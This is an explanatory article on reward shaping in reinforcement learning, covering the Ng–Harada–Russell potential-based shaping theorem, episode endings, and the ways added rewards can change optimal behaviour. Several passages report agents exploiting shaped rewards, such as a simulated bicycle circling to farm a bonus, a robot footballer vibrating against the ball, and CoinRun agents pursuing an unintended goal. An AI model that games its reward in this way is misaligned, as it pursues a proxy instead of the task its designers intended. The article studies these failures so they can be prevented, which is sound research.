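# When auxiliary training signals should be allowed to change an agent's final goals

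## What counts as changing an agent's final goal?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Learning can take a very long time when a task gives a reward only at the end, as when a robot scores nothing until it has reached for, grasped and placed an object. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of OpenAI Five, a game-playing system that went through 180 years' worth of play per day of training. So designers often add other signals, such as hints, advice from people, penalties for danger and bonuses for exploring, to speed up learning or keep the agent safe. These signals can help an agent learn its task, but they can also leave it pursuing a different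 goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into the second outcome. Their agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a target 1000 metres away. A beginner steering at random will almost never reach a target that far away, so they gave the agent extra reward for driving towards it, but no penalty for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, gaining reward on the half of each lap that approached the target and losing none on the other half. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

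The bonus made up for weaknesses in the methods of the time. Later algorithms learned to ride to the target without it, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024). But the circling bicycle is still the standard example in the literature of an added reward gone wrong. Whether it shows an agent whose final goal has changed depends on what "changed" means, and there are at least three possible meanings.

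### States, returns and values

Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. A state has to contain everything about the present that affects what happens next. For a bicycle, it must include both the angle of lean and how fast that angle is changing, because the same lean leads to a fall if the bicycle is still tipping but not if it is coming back up. An action might be a push on the handlebars. The transition probabilities give the chance that a given push in a given state leads to each possible next state.

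Klassen uses a toy bicycle problem small enough to solve by hand. It has four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the right-hand end. Every ordinary step, left or right, gives a reward of −1. The step from the fourth position into the goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the ride.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "always go right". The return is the sum of rewards that follow. From the leftmost position, "always go right" has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. With a discount factor γ below 1, later rewards count for less because the second reward is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. At γ = 0.9, the same policy has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9, or about 70.2. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting also keeps the sums finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1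 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it acts well. Without a discount, the leftmost position has a value of 97 and the one next to it 98. The Q of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. In the second position, going right has a Q of 98, while going left has a Q of −1 + 97 = 96. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q.

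### Training on one reward, judging by another

A designer judges an agent by the task reward, R, but trains it on R + F, where F is whatever reward the designer adds during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats the original problem and the training problem as two decision processes that differ only in their rewards. He then asks when a solution to the training problem also solves the original one, and when the training problem is easier to solve. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an easier problem, but the one they created had a different solution.

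The row of positions shows how this happens. Klassen adds 3 to every ordinary step to the right and nothing to steps to the left, so a step right now earns 2 and a step left still earns −1. Going straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But stepping right and then back adds 1, so an agent that does this once before heading to the goal earns 107, and one that does it twice earns 108. The agent can keep raising its total without limit by delaying its arrival in this way. On the task reward alone, each of those detours loses 2.

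That calculation leaves out discounting. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth about 78, while shuttling forever between the first two positions is worth less than 6. The best policy is then to go right everywhere, as it was before the bonus was added. With γ = 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and going to the goal about 106, so shuttling is better again. You therefore can't tell from a bonus such as "3 for every step to the right" alone whether it changes the best behaviour, because that also depends on the discount, the size of the prize and the layout of the environment. The theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) matters so much in this field because it identifies a form of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged in any environment.

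### Three readings of "the goal changed"

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. On the most literal reading, the reward function defines that goal, so any F that is not zero everywhere changes it, because the agent trains on different rewards.

Counting every change to the reward function as a change of goal gives a test that is easy to check but too broad. Doubling every reward in the row, so that each step gives −2 and arrival gives 200, changes the reward function but not the ranking of policies. Adding the bonus of 3 at γ = 0.9 also changes the reward function but not the best policy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* gives some transformations that preserve optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set. If many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, it seems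 odd to say that each is a different goal.

This suggests a second reading, on which the goal has changed if the set of optimal policies has changed. An added signal that leaves this set unchanged is called policy-invariant, and nearly all the theorems are about this property. In the bicycle example, this reading gives the intuitive answer that the goal changed, because circling earned reward under R + F and was useless under R. However, it describes only what an ideal learner would do given the rewards and the environment, and a real training run may produce a different policy.

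The third reading concerns what the trained system pursues in situations its training did not cover. Suppose somebody trains an agent on the row of positions, always with the goal on the right, and then moves the goal to the left end. The agent may well go right anyway, and it could do so even if nobody had added an F.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied agents that keep their skills in new situations but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In one example, an agent learns to reach a coin in a fixed place and, when the coin is elsewhere, competently goes to the wrong position. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) used the same kind of test in CoinRun, a simple video game. The coin was at the far right of every training level and at a random place in testing. The agent consistently reached the coin in training but ignored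 it completely in testing.

On the first two readings, this agent's goal had not changed. The reward was always for the coin, and fetching the coin was always optimal. But in training, "get the coin" and "run to the far right" had earned the same reward on every level, so the reward did not steer the learning algorithm toward either one.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that does worse than an incompetent one would. The agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at first, and in training it has an "expert" partner that visits them correctly. Although the reward is correct throughout, the agent learns to follow its partner. When paired with an "anti-expert", it follows that partner too and collects a large negative reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

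The third reading is probably the one most people have in mind when they worry about what an AI system wants, but it is also the hardest to establish. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* says only that the model "behaves as though it is optimizing an unintended goal". An agent that runs past the coin might be trying to reach the right-hand wall. Or, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, it might simply fail to recognise a coin that is not next to a wall, in which case the fault lies as much in its perception as in its goal. Telling these explanations apart requires testing the agent on a range of levels where they predict different behaviour, and for most systems nobody has done this.

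So an added signal can change the reward without changing the best policy, and a system can acquire an unintended goal without any added signal. A proof of policy invariance settles the question under the second reading but not the third, which requires experiments, including those on trained language models.

### What the signal is for

Whether a change would be bad depends on why somebody sent the signal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes by watching what she chooses. Offered ice cream or vegetables, she takes the vegetables. The assistant would observe the same choice whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. But in the first case it should cook vegetables more often, while in the second, if she loves ice cream, it should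 look for a healthier ice cream.

An auxiliary signal can carry information about means, carry information about ends, or set a limit on acceptable behaviour. A coach beside the bicycle might give all three. "Turn left here" is about means, so the agent should follow it only as long as it gets the bicycle to the target, and drop it on discovering a better road. "The passenger gets sick on sharp bends" is about ends. The task reward had left something out, and the agent should ride more gently from now on even if it arrives later. "Keep off the pavement" sets a limit, which the agent is supposed to obey however much time it would save by breaking it.

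This is only a way of sorting cases, and many signals don't fit it neatly. A penalty of 10 for falling over is partly a hint about means, because a fall stops the bicycle from arriving. But a fall may also damage the bicycle, which the owner cares about for its own sake. Or the owner may want no falls at all, in which case a penalty of 10 is the wrong kind of signal, because an agent will accept it whenever it expects to gain 11 by falling. The agent can't tell from the number which of these the designer meant, and people often don't know either or have never asked themselves.

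### Four ways for a signal to enter training

A signal's purpose is separate from the route by which it reaches the agent. Bahrpeyma sorts the routes into four classes, according to what they do to the task reward. The review is mainly about signals that designers or algorithms revise during training, but the classes are just as useful for fixed signals. The labels are Bahrpeyma's own. Bahrpeyma gathered the works by following citations from a few founding papers, without a systematic search, so it is better to use the review to see what kinds of work exist than to judge how common each kind is.

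- Adding. The agent receives R + F, and the task reward is still there in the sum. The bicycle bonus belongs here, as do bonuses for novelty when they come on top of a task reward.
- Replacing. The agent trains on a substitute for R. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, in which a model fitted to people's judgements supplies the reward.
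- Redistributing or relabelling. The designer rearranges the task signal that is already there. One method takes the single score for a finished piece of text and spreads it over the individual words and word fragments, keeping the total the same. Another changes the goal after the fact, so that an attempt that ended in the wrong place counts as a success at reaching that place.
- Guiding. The reward stays as it was, and the intervention falls on something else: which actions the agent tries, how the algorithm computes its updates, or which tasks it practises on.

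The invariance theorems apply directly only to the additive class. They compare the best policies under R with the best policies under R + F. The proofs track F's contribution to the return and show that it cannot change which action is best in any state. This requires that R remain in the sum and that F be an identifiable term.

When a reward R̂ replaces the original reward R instead of adding to it, R̂ can still be written as R + F by defining F as R̂ − R. But showing that this difference is harmless requires knowing enough about R to compare the two, and designers tend to use learned rewards precisely because they cannot write R down. Bahrpeyma therefore treats invariance as undefined for replacements unless an explicit construction ties the substitute to the original task. Without one, the only check is something outside the reward, such as human judgement of the results.

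Redistributing reward within an episode is safe if there is no discount and every complete episode keeps the same total, because every policy then has the same expected return as before. With a discount, that argument fails because timing matters. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 72.9 on the fourth step but as 100 on the first. Relabelling can change the total itself, so the argument does not generally apply to it even without a discount.

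With guidance, the agent's reward is R throughout training, so the set of optimal policies does not change, but the agent may not reach one of them. Behboudian and colleagues' method pushes the agent's choice of actions towards a person's advice early in training, then fades the push to zero. In their experiments, the agent still converged to the optimal policy when the advice was misleading. This works because once the push reaches zero, the agent chooses actions based on what it has learned from R. If the push towards bad advice never faded, the agent could keep choosing the wrong actions indefinitely, even though its reward function had not changed.

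## Which added rewards provably leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The bonus of 3 for every step to the right failed because stepping back to the left carried no extra penalty. Klassen fixes this by subtracting 3 whenever the agent steps left. A step right followed by a step left now earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as under the task reward alone, so the agent has no reason to delay reaching the goal.

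We can also describe the repair by assigning the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and giving the agent the change in the number as a reward at every step. A function like this, which scores how promising each state is, is called a potential and written Φ. It works like height on a hillside. The height you gain between two points is the same whichever route you take, and a walk that ends where it began gains none. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalises this comparison, with potentials corresponding to potential energy in physics.

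Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe a robot footballer that gets extra reward for reaching the ball. It can learn to vibrate against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never try to score. If having the ball were instead a state with a higher potential, the robot would lose the reward it had gained each time it lost contact, so vibrating would earn it nothing.

### The theorem

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell concerns an added reward F that may depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. F is potential-based if there is some function Φ such that, for every step from a state s to a state s′,

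F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency. If F is potential-based, then every policy that is optimal under R + F is also optimal under R, and every policy that is optimal under R is also optimal under R + F. This holds for any task reward and any transition probabilities.
- Necessity. If F is not potential-based, then there is some environment, with its own transition probabilities and task reward, in which adding F changes the best behaviour.

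The theorem holds when the number of states is finite and γ is below 1. If γ equals 1, every policy must also eventually reach an end state where the agent stays for good and earns no more reward.

The first half holds even when Φ is a poor guide. A designer can give the highest potential to the worst state in the environment, and the optimal policies stay the same, although bad potentials can waste a lot of training.

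### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose the agent starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, the three added rewards contribute the following to its return:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ² × [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second step adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After three steps the total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and after T steps it is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum because the intermediate terms cancel.

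If γ is below 1 and the agent carries on forever, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. The added rewards then total −Φ(s₀), which the agent's choices can't affect because the starting state is fixed before it acts.

The same holds on average when chance affects where the agent goes, because every possible path from s₀ carries the same −Φ(s₀). Now let the agent start in a state s and take an action a. Writing Q′ for the Q of that action under R + F,

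Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action. If braking had a higher Q than turning in some state, it still does, by the same margin. The best actions in every state are therefore unchanged, and so are the optimal policies. Klassen derives the same equation differently, by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q, and notes that it holds for every policy, not just optimal ones. A policy that falls 2 short of the best return under R + F therefore also falls 2 short under R. This matters because training often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

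The added rewards cancel only if the agent loses the same amount when it leaves a state as it gained when it arrived. A designer can therefore revise Φ during training, provided Φ doesn't change between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential as the agent trains. Researchers have also built potentials over state-action pairs, potentials over the agent's whole history, and potentials that the agent learns from advice.

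### One bonus in two forms

A smaller example shows the cancellation in numbers. From state A the agent can only go to state B. From B it can go back to A, or finish and collect a reward of 10. No other move earns task reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Starting from A, the agent's discounted return is 0.9 × 10 = 9 if it goes to B and finishes, and 0 if it loops between A and B forever.

Suppose the designer encourages the agent to reach B by adding a plain bonus of 3 for each arrival. Finishing is now worth 3 + 9 = 12. But an agent that loops collects 3 on the first step, the third, the fifth and so on, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.79, so the best policy under R + F never finishes.

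With potentials, the designer sets Φ(B) = 3 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The step from A to B then pays 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and leaving B in either direction costs 3. Here is how the two policies compare, starting from A:

| Training reward | Go to B and finish | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 9 | 0 |
| Plain bonus of 3 for entering B | 12 | 15.79 |
| Potential of 3 at B | 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9 | 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 on every lap |

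The returns in the last row match those in the first because A has a potential of zero. If the agent started in B, the added reward would lower both policies' returns by 3. In B, the Q-value of finishing falls from 10 to 7, and the Q-value of going back to A and finishing on the next visit to B falls from 8.1 to 5.1, so finishing is still better by 1.9.

The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, and Parr notes that people who use shaping sometimes do. If the designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, each arrival adds the full Φ(s′) rather than 0.9 of it, and the extra tenth amounts to a plain bonus. With Φ(B) = 3, that bonus is 0.3, too small to change the best policy here. With Φ(B) = 30, the bonus is 3, and the returns are 12 for finishing and 15.79 for looping, the same as with the plain bonus above.

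### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The second half of the theorem follows from a short argument. Suppose F never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever the task reward. If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal because every policy has zero return. Every policy must then still be optimal when the agent trains on F alone, so all policies must have the same return, V(s), from any state s. For a step from s to s′, V(s) must equal F + γV(s′), so F = V(s) − γV(s′). Defining Φ as −V gives F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential-based form.

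The plain bonus for entering B changes which behaviour is best. If finishing earns no task reward, looping and finishing are both worth 0 without the bonus, but with it looping is worth 15.79 and finishing is worth 3.

This argument assumes that the agent's action determines the next state. If the next state is random, the argument fixes only the average of F over the possible next states, so the values of F for individual states can still vary as long as that average stays the same. This freedom disappears if F has to work for all transition probabilities, as in the 1999 theorem.

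Jenner and colleagues asked whether a designer who knows something about the environment has more options. For example, the designer might know that a robot on a grid can't jump between distant squares, but not know where the walls are. They proved that potentials are still the only safe form, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, two different actions could lead to them. Knowing which moves are impossible therefore gives the designer few extra options. Their theorem still assumes that the task reward could be anything, and the argument above suggests why that is enough to rule out other forms.

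Their paper also gives a practical check, which compares the discounted bonus on two two-step routes that start in the same state and end in the same state. If the totals differ, the bonus is not potential-based. On the row of positions with γ = 0.9, an agent in the second position gets a bonus of 3 for stepping right and then left, but 2.7 for stepping left and then right, so the original bonus fails. With the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, both routes total −0.57. Passing the check for every such pair proves that a bonus is potential-based only in environments where any two alternative steps out of a state can be followed by steps that lead to the same state.

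The second half of the theorem shows only that a bonus of another form does harm in some environment, which may not be the one a designer is working with. If the prize for finishing were 20 instead of 10, the plain bonus of 3 would make finishing worth 21, while looping would still be worth only 15.79. The break-even point is a prize of about 14.2, and a designer who knows that the prize is above that can use the plain bonus without changing the best policy. The abstract of the 1999 paper likewise states that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made". Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes take the theorem to mean that every useful added reward must be potential-based, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

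A reward derived from a potential therefore leaves the best behaviour unchanged even if the designer knows nothing about the task. This guarantee is most useful when the designer knows little, for instance when the task is too complicated for anyone to work out the returns by hand.

### Where an episode ends

In the proof, the agent acts forever, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes. In most training, an episode stops after some number of steps N, when the agent reaches a goal, crashes or runs out of time, and the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains. This term depends on where the agent ended up and how long it took to get there, and the agent's choices affect both.

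Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which shaping makes the agent choose the worse of two exits. The agent starts in a state with potential 0. The first exit has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second is better on task reward alone. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the two exits are worth 900 and 109.

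This doesn't contradict the theorem. In the version without an end, an agent that took the first exit would stay there forever, and F would add 0.9 × 1000 − 1000 = −100 at every further step. The discounted sum of these penalties is −900, which cancels the 900 the agent received for entering. Real training stops the episode at the exit, so the agent keeps the 900 and never receives the penalties.

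The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The two exits are then worth 0 and 100 again. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but found that this was not enough. Suppose a corridor leads to each exit, and the corridors, rather than the exits, have the potentials of 1000 and 10. With no shaping reward on the last step, the route to the worthless exit is worth 900 and the other route is worth 9 + 90 = 99. With the ordinary formula and a potential of zero at the exits, entering the first corridor still gives a reward of 900, but leaving it gives −1000, and the discounted total is 0. The other route is worth 90, the same as with the task reward alone.

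The same rule applies to time limits. If training cuts every episode off after 500 steps, whatever state the agent is in at step 500 needs a potential of zero at that point in the episode. The state can keep its usual potential whenever an episode continues past it.

Even with a single exit, a nonzero potential there can change the best behaviour. In Klassen's row the goal has a potential of 9, but this changes nothing because there is no discount and every ride that arrives gets the same 9. With a discount, a positive potential at the exit is worth more to an agent that gets there sooner, and a negative one gives the agent a reason to stay away. In the A and B example, a potential of −20 at the end (and zero at A and B) would make finishing worth 9 − 16.2 = −7.2, so the agent would do better to keep looping for a reward of 0.

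Meeting all these conditions in a modern training system can be difficult. *TACO* (2026), a method for training AI agents to use tools, adds a difference of potentials to its reward and states the theorem with a potential of zero at the end. But its training procedure rescales the signal across groups of whole attempts instead of adding an exact difference at each step. The paper therefore calls its use of the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

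### Adding the same amount to every reward

Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best, because rewards are given at each step and an outcome that takes more steps collects the constant more often. In utility theory, the study of rational choice from which reinforcement learning takes much of its mathematics, adding a constant is harmless. Utilities are assigned to whole outcomes, so adding 2 to each one doesn't change how any two outcomes compare.

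The row of positions shows this without any discount. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, which is the agent's only reason to hurry. Adding 1 to every reward raises this to 0, so an agent that wanders for an hour before reaching the goal does as well as one that goes straight there. Adding 2 makes every step's reward positive, so the agent does best by never arriving. Subtracting a constant instead favours finishing sooner. If an agent can earn a total of 5 by taking one step to a near exit, or 10 by taking five steps to a far one, subtracting 2 from the reward for each step reduces those totals to 3 and 0, and the near exit becomes the better choice.

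Adding a constant c to the reward at every step is harmless in a task that never ends, with γ below 1, because every policy gains the same total, c/(1 − γ). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is potential-based shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state. For c = 2 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −20 everywhere. If episodes end, the potential needs to be zero at the end, so a constant causes problems for the same reason that exits do. If all episodes have the same length, the leftover from the nonzero final potential is the same for all of them, and the constant is still harmless.

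Bonuses that an agent can earn at every step have a similar effect. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examined reward functions that language models wrote with no guarantee of policy invariance, and it warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or make the agent delay finishing. Giving a bonus only the first time the agent reaches a milestone stops it from accumulating. It can still change which route the agent prefers, because only routes through the milestone include the bonus.

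### Potentials as starting guesses

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a second explanation of why potential-based shaping is safe, one that shows more about what kind of signal it is. The result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every action in every state. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action it has just taken a fraction of the way towards a better-informed figure, which is the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

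Wiewiora compares two learners. One trains on R + F and starts with, say, zeros throughout its table. The other trains on R alone, but its table starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. If both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections at every step.

In the A and B example with Φ(B) = 3, the first learner gets a shaping reward of 2.7 for going from A to B. Every value in its table is zero, so its error is 2.7. The second learner gets no reward for this step, but its table starts with a value of 3 for B, so its error is also 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. When both finish, the first receives 10 − 3 = 7 where its table had 0, and the second receives 10 where its table had 3, so both errors are 7. If each learner corrects half of this error, the first now has a value of 3.5 for finishing and the second has 6.5. Their tables always differ by Φ, and with enough experience the first settles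 on 7 and the second on the true value of 10.

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, because adding 3 to every estimate for B changes none of the comparisons. Wiewiora shows that this covers the usual methods: always taking the action with the highest estimate, usually taking that action but occasionally a random one, and choosing at random but favouring actions with higher estimates.

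So giving B a potential of 3 has the same effect as having the agent assume, before it has any experience, that B is worth 3. If the assumption is wrong, experience corrects it. Experience won't correct a plain bonus of 3 for entering B, because under R + F entering B really is worth 3 every time. This is probably the clearest formal counterpart of the distinction between means and ends, since the potential gives the agent an initial belief about how to get reward, while the plain bonus changes what is rewarded.

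The best potential Φ equals the true value of every state, though a designer who knew those values would not need to train the agent. With this potential, A has a potential of 9 and B of 10. The step from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and finishing gives 10 − 10 = 0. Going back to A gives 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, which is how much the agent loses in the long run by making that mistake. The agent only has to consider the next reward, because any loss shows up immediately.

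In practice people use estimates. Klassen describes two experiments from the 1999 paper. In the first, an agent crossed a grid where each step gave a reward of -1, and it moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In the second, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential was an estimate of the remaining travel time, scaled down as the agent collected more flags. Both estimates were crude, but neither could change the optimal policy.

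Wiewiora concludes that when the set of states is small and finite, the designer should set the starting values in the table directly and skip the shaping rewards. Shaping may still be useful where the states are continuous and there is no table to fill in. He also warns that low starting values can make an agent take exponentially long to find a goal for the first time, and potentials can cause the same problem.

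Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, where correcting one estimate also shifts others, or for agents whose choices depend on the size of the estimates and not only on the differences between them. The 1999 theorem doesn't depend on the equivalence.

### Other changes that keep the best policies

Potentials are the only added rewards that are safe for every task, but other changes can be safe for a particular task. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) set out to list all the safe changes. They were interested in programs that, like Alice's assistant, work out what somebody wants by watching them act, so they needed to know which changes to a reward do not affect behaviour.

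| Change | What the designer does | Where the best policies stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Every environment with the same γ, if Φ is zero where episodes end |
| Positive scaling | Multiplies every reward by the same positive number | Every environment |
| Redistribution over next states | Moves reward between the possible results of an action, keeping the average | Environments with the same transition probabilities |
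| Optimality-preserving change | Picks any new values for the states, then sets rewards so that only the best actions reach them | The environment for which the designer worked it out |
| Masking | Changes the reward for steps the agent can never reach | States the agent can reach, while those steps stay out of reach |

When an action's outcome depends on chance, the argument for necessity does not rule out moving reward between the possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. This leaves the best behaviour unchanged at first, but can alter it if the probabilities change. Suppose a cyclist can end a ride on a paved road, for a reward of 5, or on a gravel path that is equally likely to be dry or muddy, for a reward of 4 either way. Changing the gravel reward to 8 when dry and 0 when muddy keeps its average at 4, so the paved road is still the better choice. If the weather then improves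 and the path is dry nine times out of ten, gravel is worth 7.2 on average under the changed reward. The cyclist therefore takes the gravel path, although it is still worth only 4 under the task reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities change for every action in every state, redistribution can make any policy look optimal in the new environment. A reward that gives perfect behaviour in a simulator can therefore lead to completely wrong behaviour on a real road, even if nobody made a mistake about the simulator.

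Optimality-preserving changes are the widest class. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies in a given environment if and only if they differ by such a change. One example is a penalty for an action that was never the best one. If state B had a second exit worth 2, next to the one worth 10, the best policy would be to take the exit worth 10 with or without a penalty of 5 for using the other.

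The fine does change how the other policies rank. From A, the small exit used to be worth 1.8 and looping 0, but now the small exit is worth −2.7, so looping ranks above it. An agent that never discovers the large exit will end up with a worse policy than it would have had without the fine. To rule this out, the designer has to preserve the whole ranking of policies, not just the top. Skalse and colleagues left that case to future work, and Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states.

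To use the widest class, the designer also has to know which actions are best before adding the signal, and people usually add a signal because they don't know this. The fine, for example, is harmless only because the agent can reach the exit worth 10. If that exit is locked, the small exit becomes the best option, but the fine makes the agent avoid it and loop forever. Potential-based shaping and positive scaling are the only entries in the table that don't require this knowledge, and they still work if the agent later moves to an environment where its actions have different results.

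## What can still change when the optimal policy does not?

The 1999 theorem is about optimal policies, but an agent in training rarely reaches one. It stops after a limited number of steps, it has tried some actions far more often than others, and, if it uses a neural network, it only approximates the values. Adding a potential affects all of this, so two agents with the same optimal policies can finish training with different behaviour, and one may fail at a task that the other solves.

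### Ties between optimal policies

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left and right paths each lead in one more step to the same exit, worth 10. With γ = 0.9, both choices have a Q-value of 9, so both are optimal. The designer gives the left path a potential of 3 and everything else a potential of 0.

The agent uses tabular Q-learning with all estimates starting at 0. It corrects half of its error after each step and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it has tried each path once. Going left earned a shaping reward of 2.7, so its estimate for left is 1.35. Going right earned nothing, so its estimate for right is still 0. From then on the agent goes left every time. Its estimate for left climbs towards 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, while its estimate for right stays at 0. If the designer had put the potential on the right path, the agent would have learned to go right.

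The theorem holds in both cases because the agent ends up with an optimal policy. Whether the choice matters depends on what the task reward left out. If the left path crosses a flower bed and R contains no penalty for trampling flowers, a potential that was supposed to be harmless determines whether the agent tramples them.

With several agents, the choice can also affect how much task reward they earn. The usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, but agents can earn more task reward in some equilibria than in others.

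Two robots in a warehouse can move a large crate together, which earns each of them 10. Either can move a small crate alone for 6, and a robot that goes to the large crate without its partner earns 0. Both going to the large crate is an equilibrium, and so is both taking small crates. A robot whose partner chooses at random earns 5 on average at the large crate and 6 at a small one, so robots that begin by choosing at random may well settle on small crates. A potential at the large crate can keep them going there long enough to learn that they can earn 10, while a potential at the small crates would push them toward the small ones.

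*An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested three shaping schemes in KeepAway, a simulated football drill. The schemes encouraged behaviour such as keeping a minimum distance from teammates or taking on particular roles. The paper notes that, in theory, shaping alters only the agents' exploration and not the equilibria. But exploration can matter a great deal. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) reports that shaping can significantly improve the performance of the agents' final joint policy. The proof that shaping preserves the equilibria does not rule out a badly chosen potential making that performance worse.

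### Potentials that change during training

The 2012 paper is better known for a different result. Earlier proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes, and Devlin and Kudenko removed that assumption. Their added reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. When the agent leaves a state, it gives back the potential that the state had on arrival, even if the designer has revised it since.

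The A and B example shows why the times have to match. Suppose B's potential is 3 when the agent arrives, drops to 0 before it leaves, and returns to 3 afterwards. If the designer uses the latest potential when the agent leaves, the agent earns 2.7 on every arrival and loses nothing on leaving, so the potential acts as a plain bonus. Finishing is then worth 2.7 + 9 = 11.7, while looping forever is worth 2.7/(1 − 0.81), or about 14.2. If the designer instead uses the potential from the time of arrival, the agent loses 3 each time it leaves, and looping is worth 0.

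According to Bahrpeyma, the result requires a discount factor below 1. The potentials must also stay within fixed bounds or, if episodes end, have a final value that doesn't depend on the last action. The designer must already know each potential when the agent makes the move. Under these conditions, the potential doesn't have to converge.

However, a changing potential is harder to think of as a belief about means. Wiewiora showed that a fixed potential acts like a starting guess, which experience then corrects. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this equivalence doesn't hold for potentials that change over time. A designer who keeps revising the potential can influence what the agent explores throughout training.

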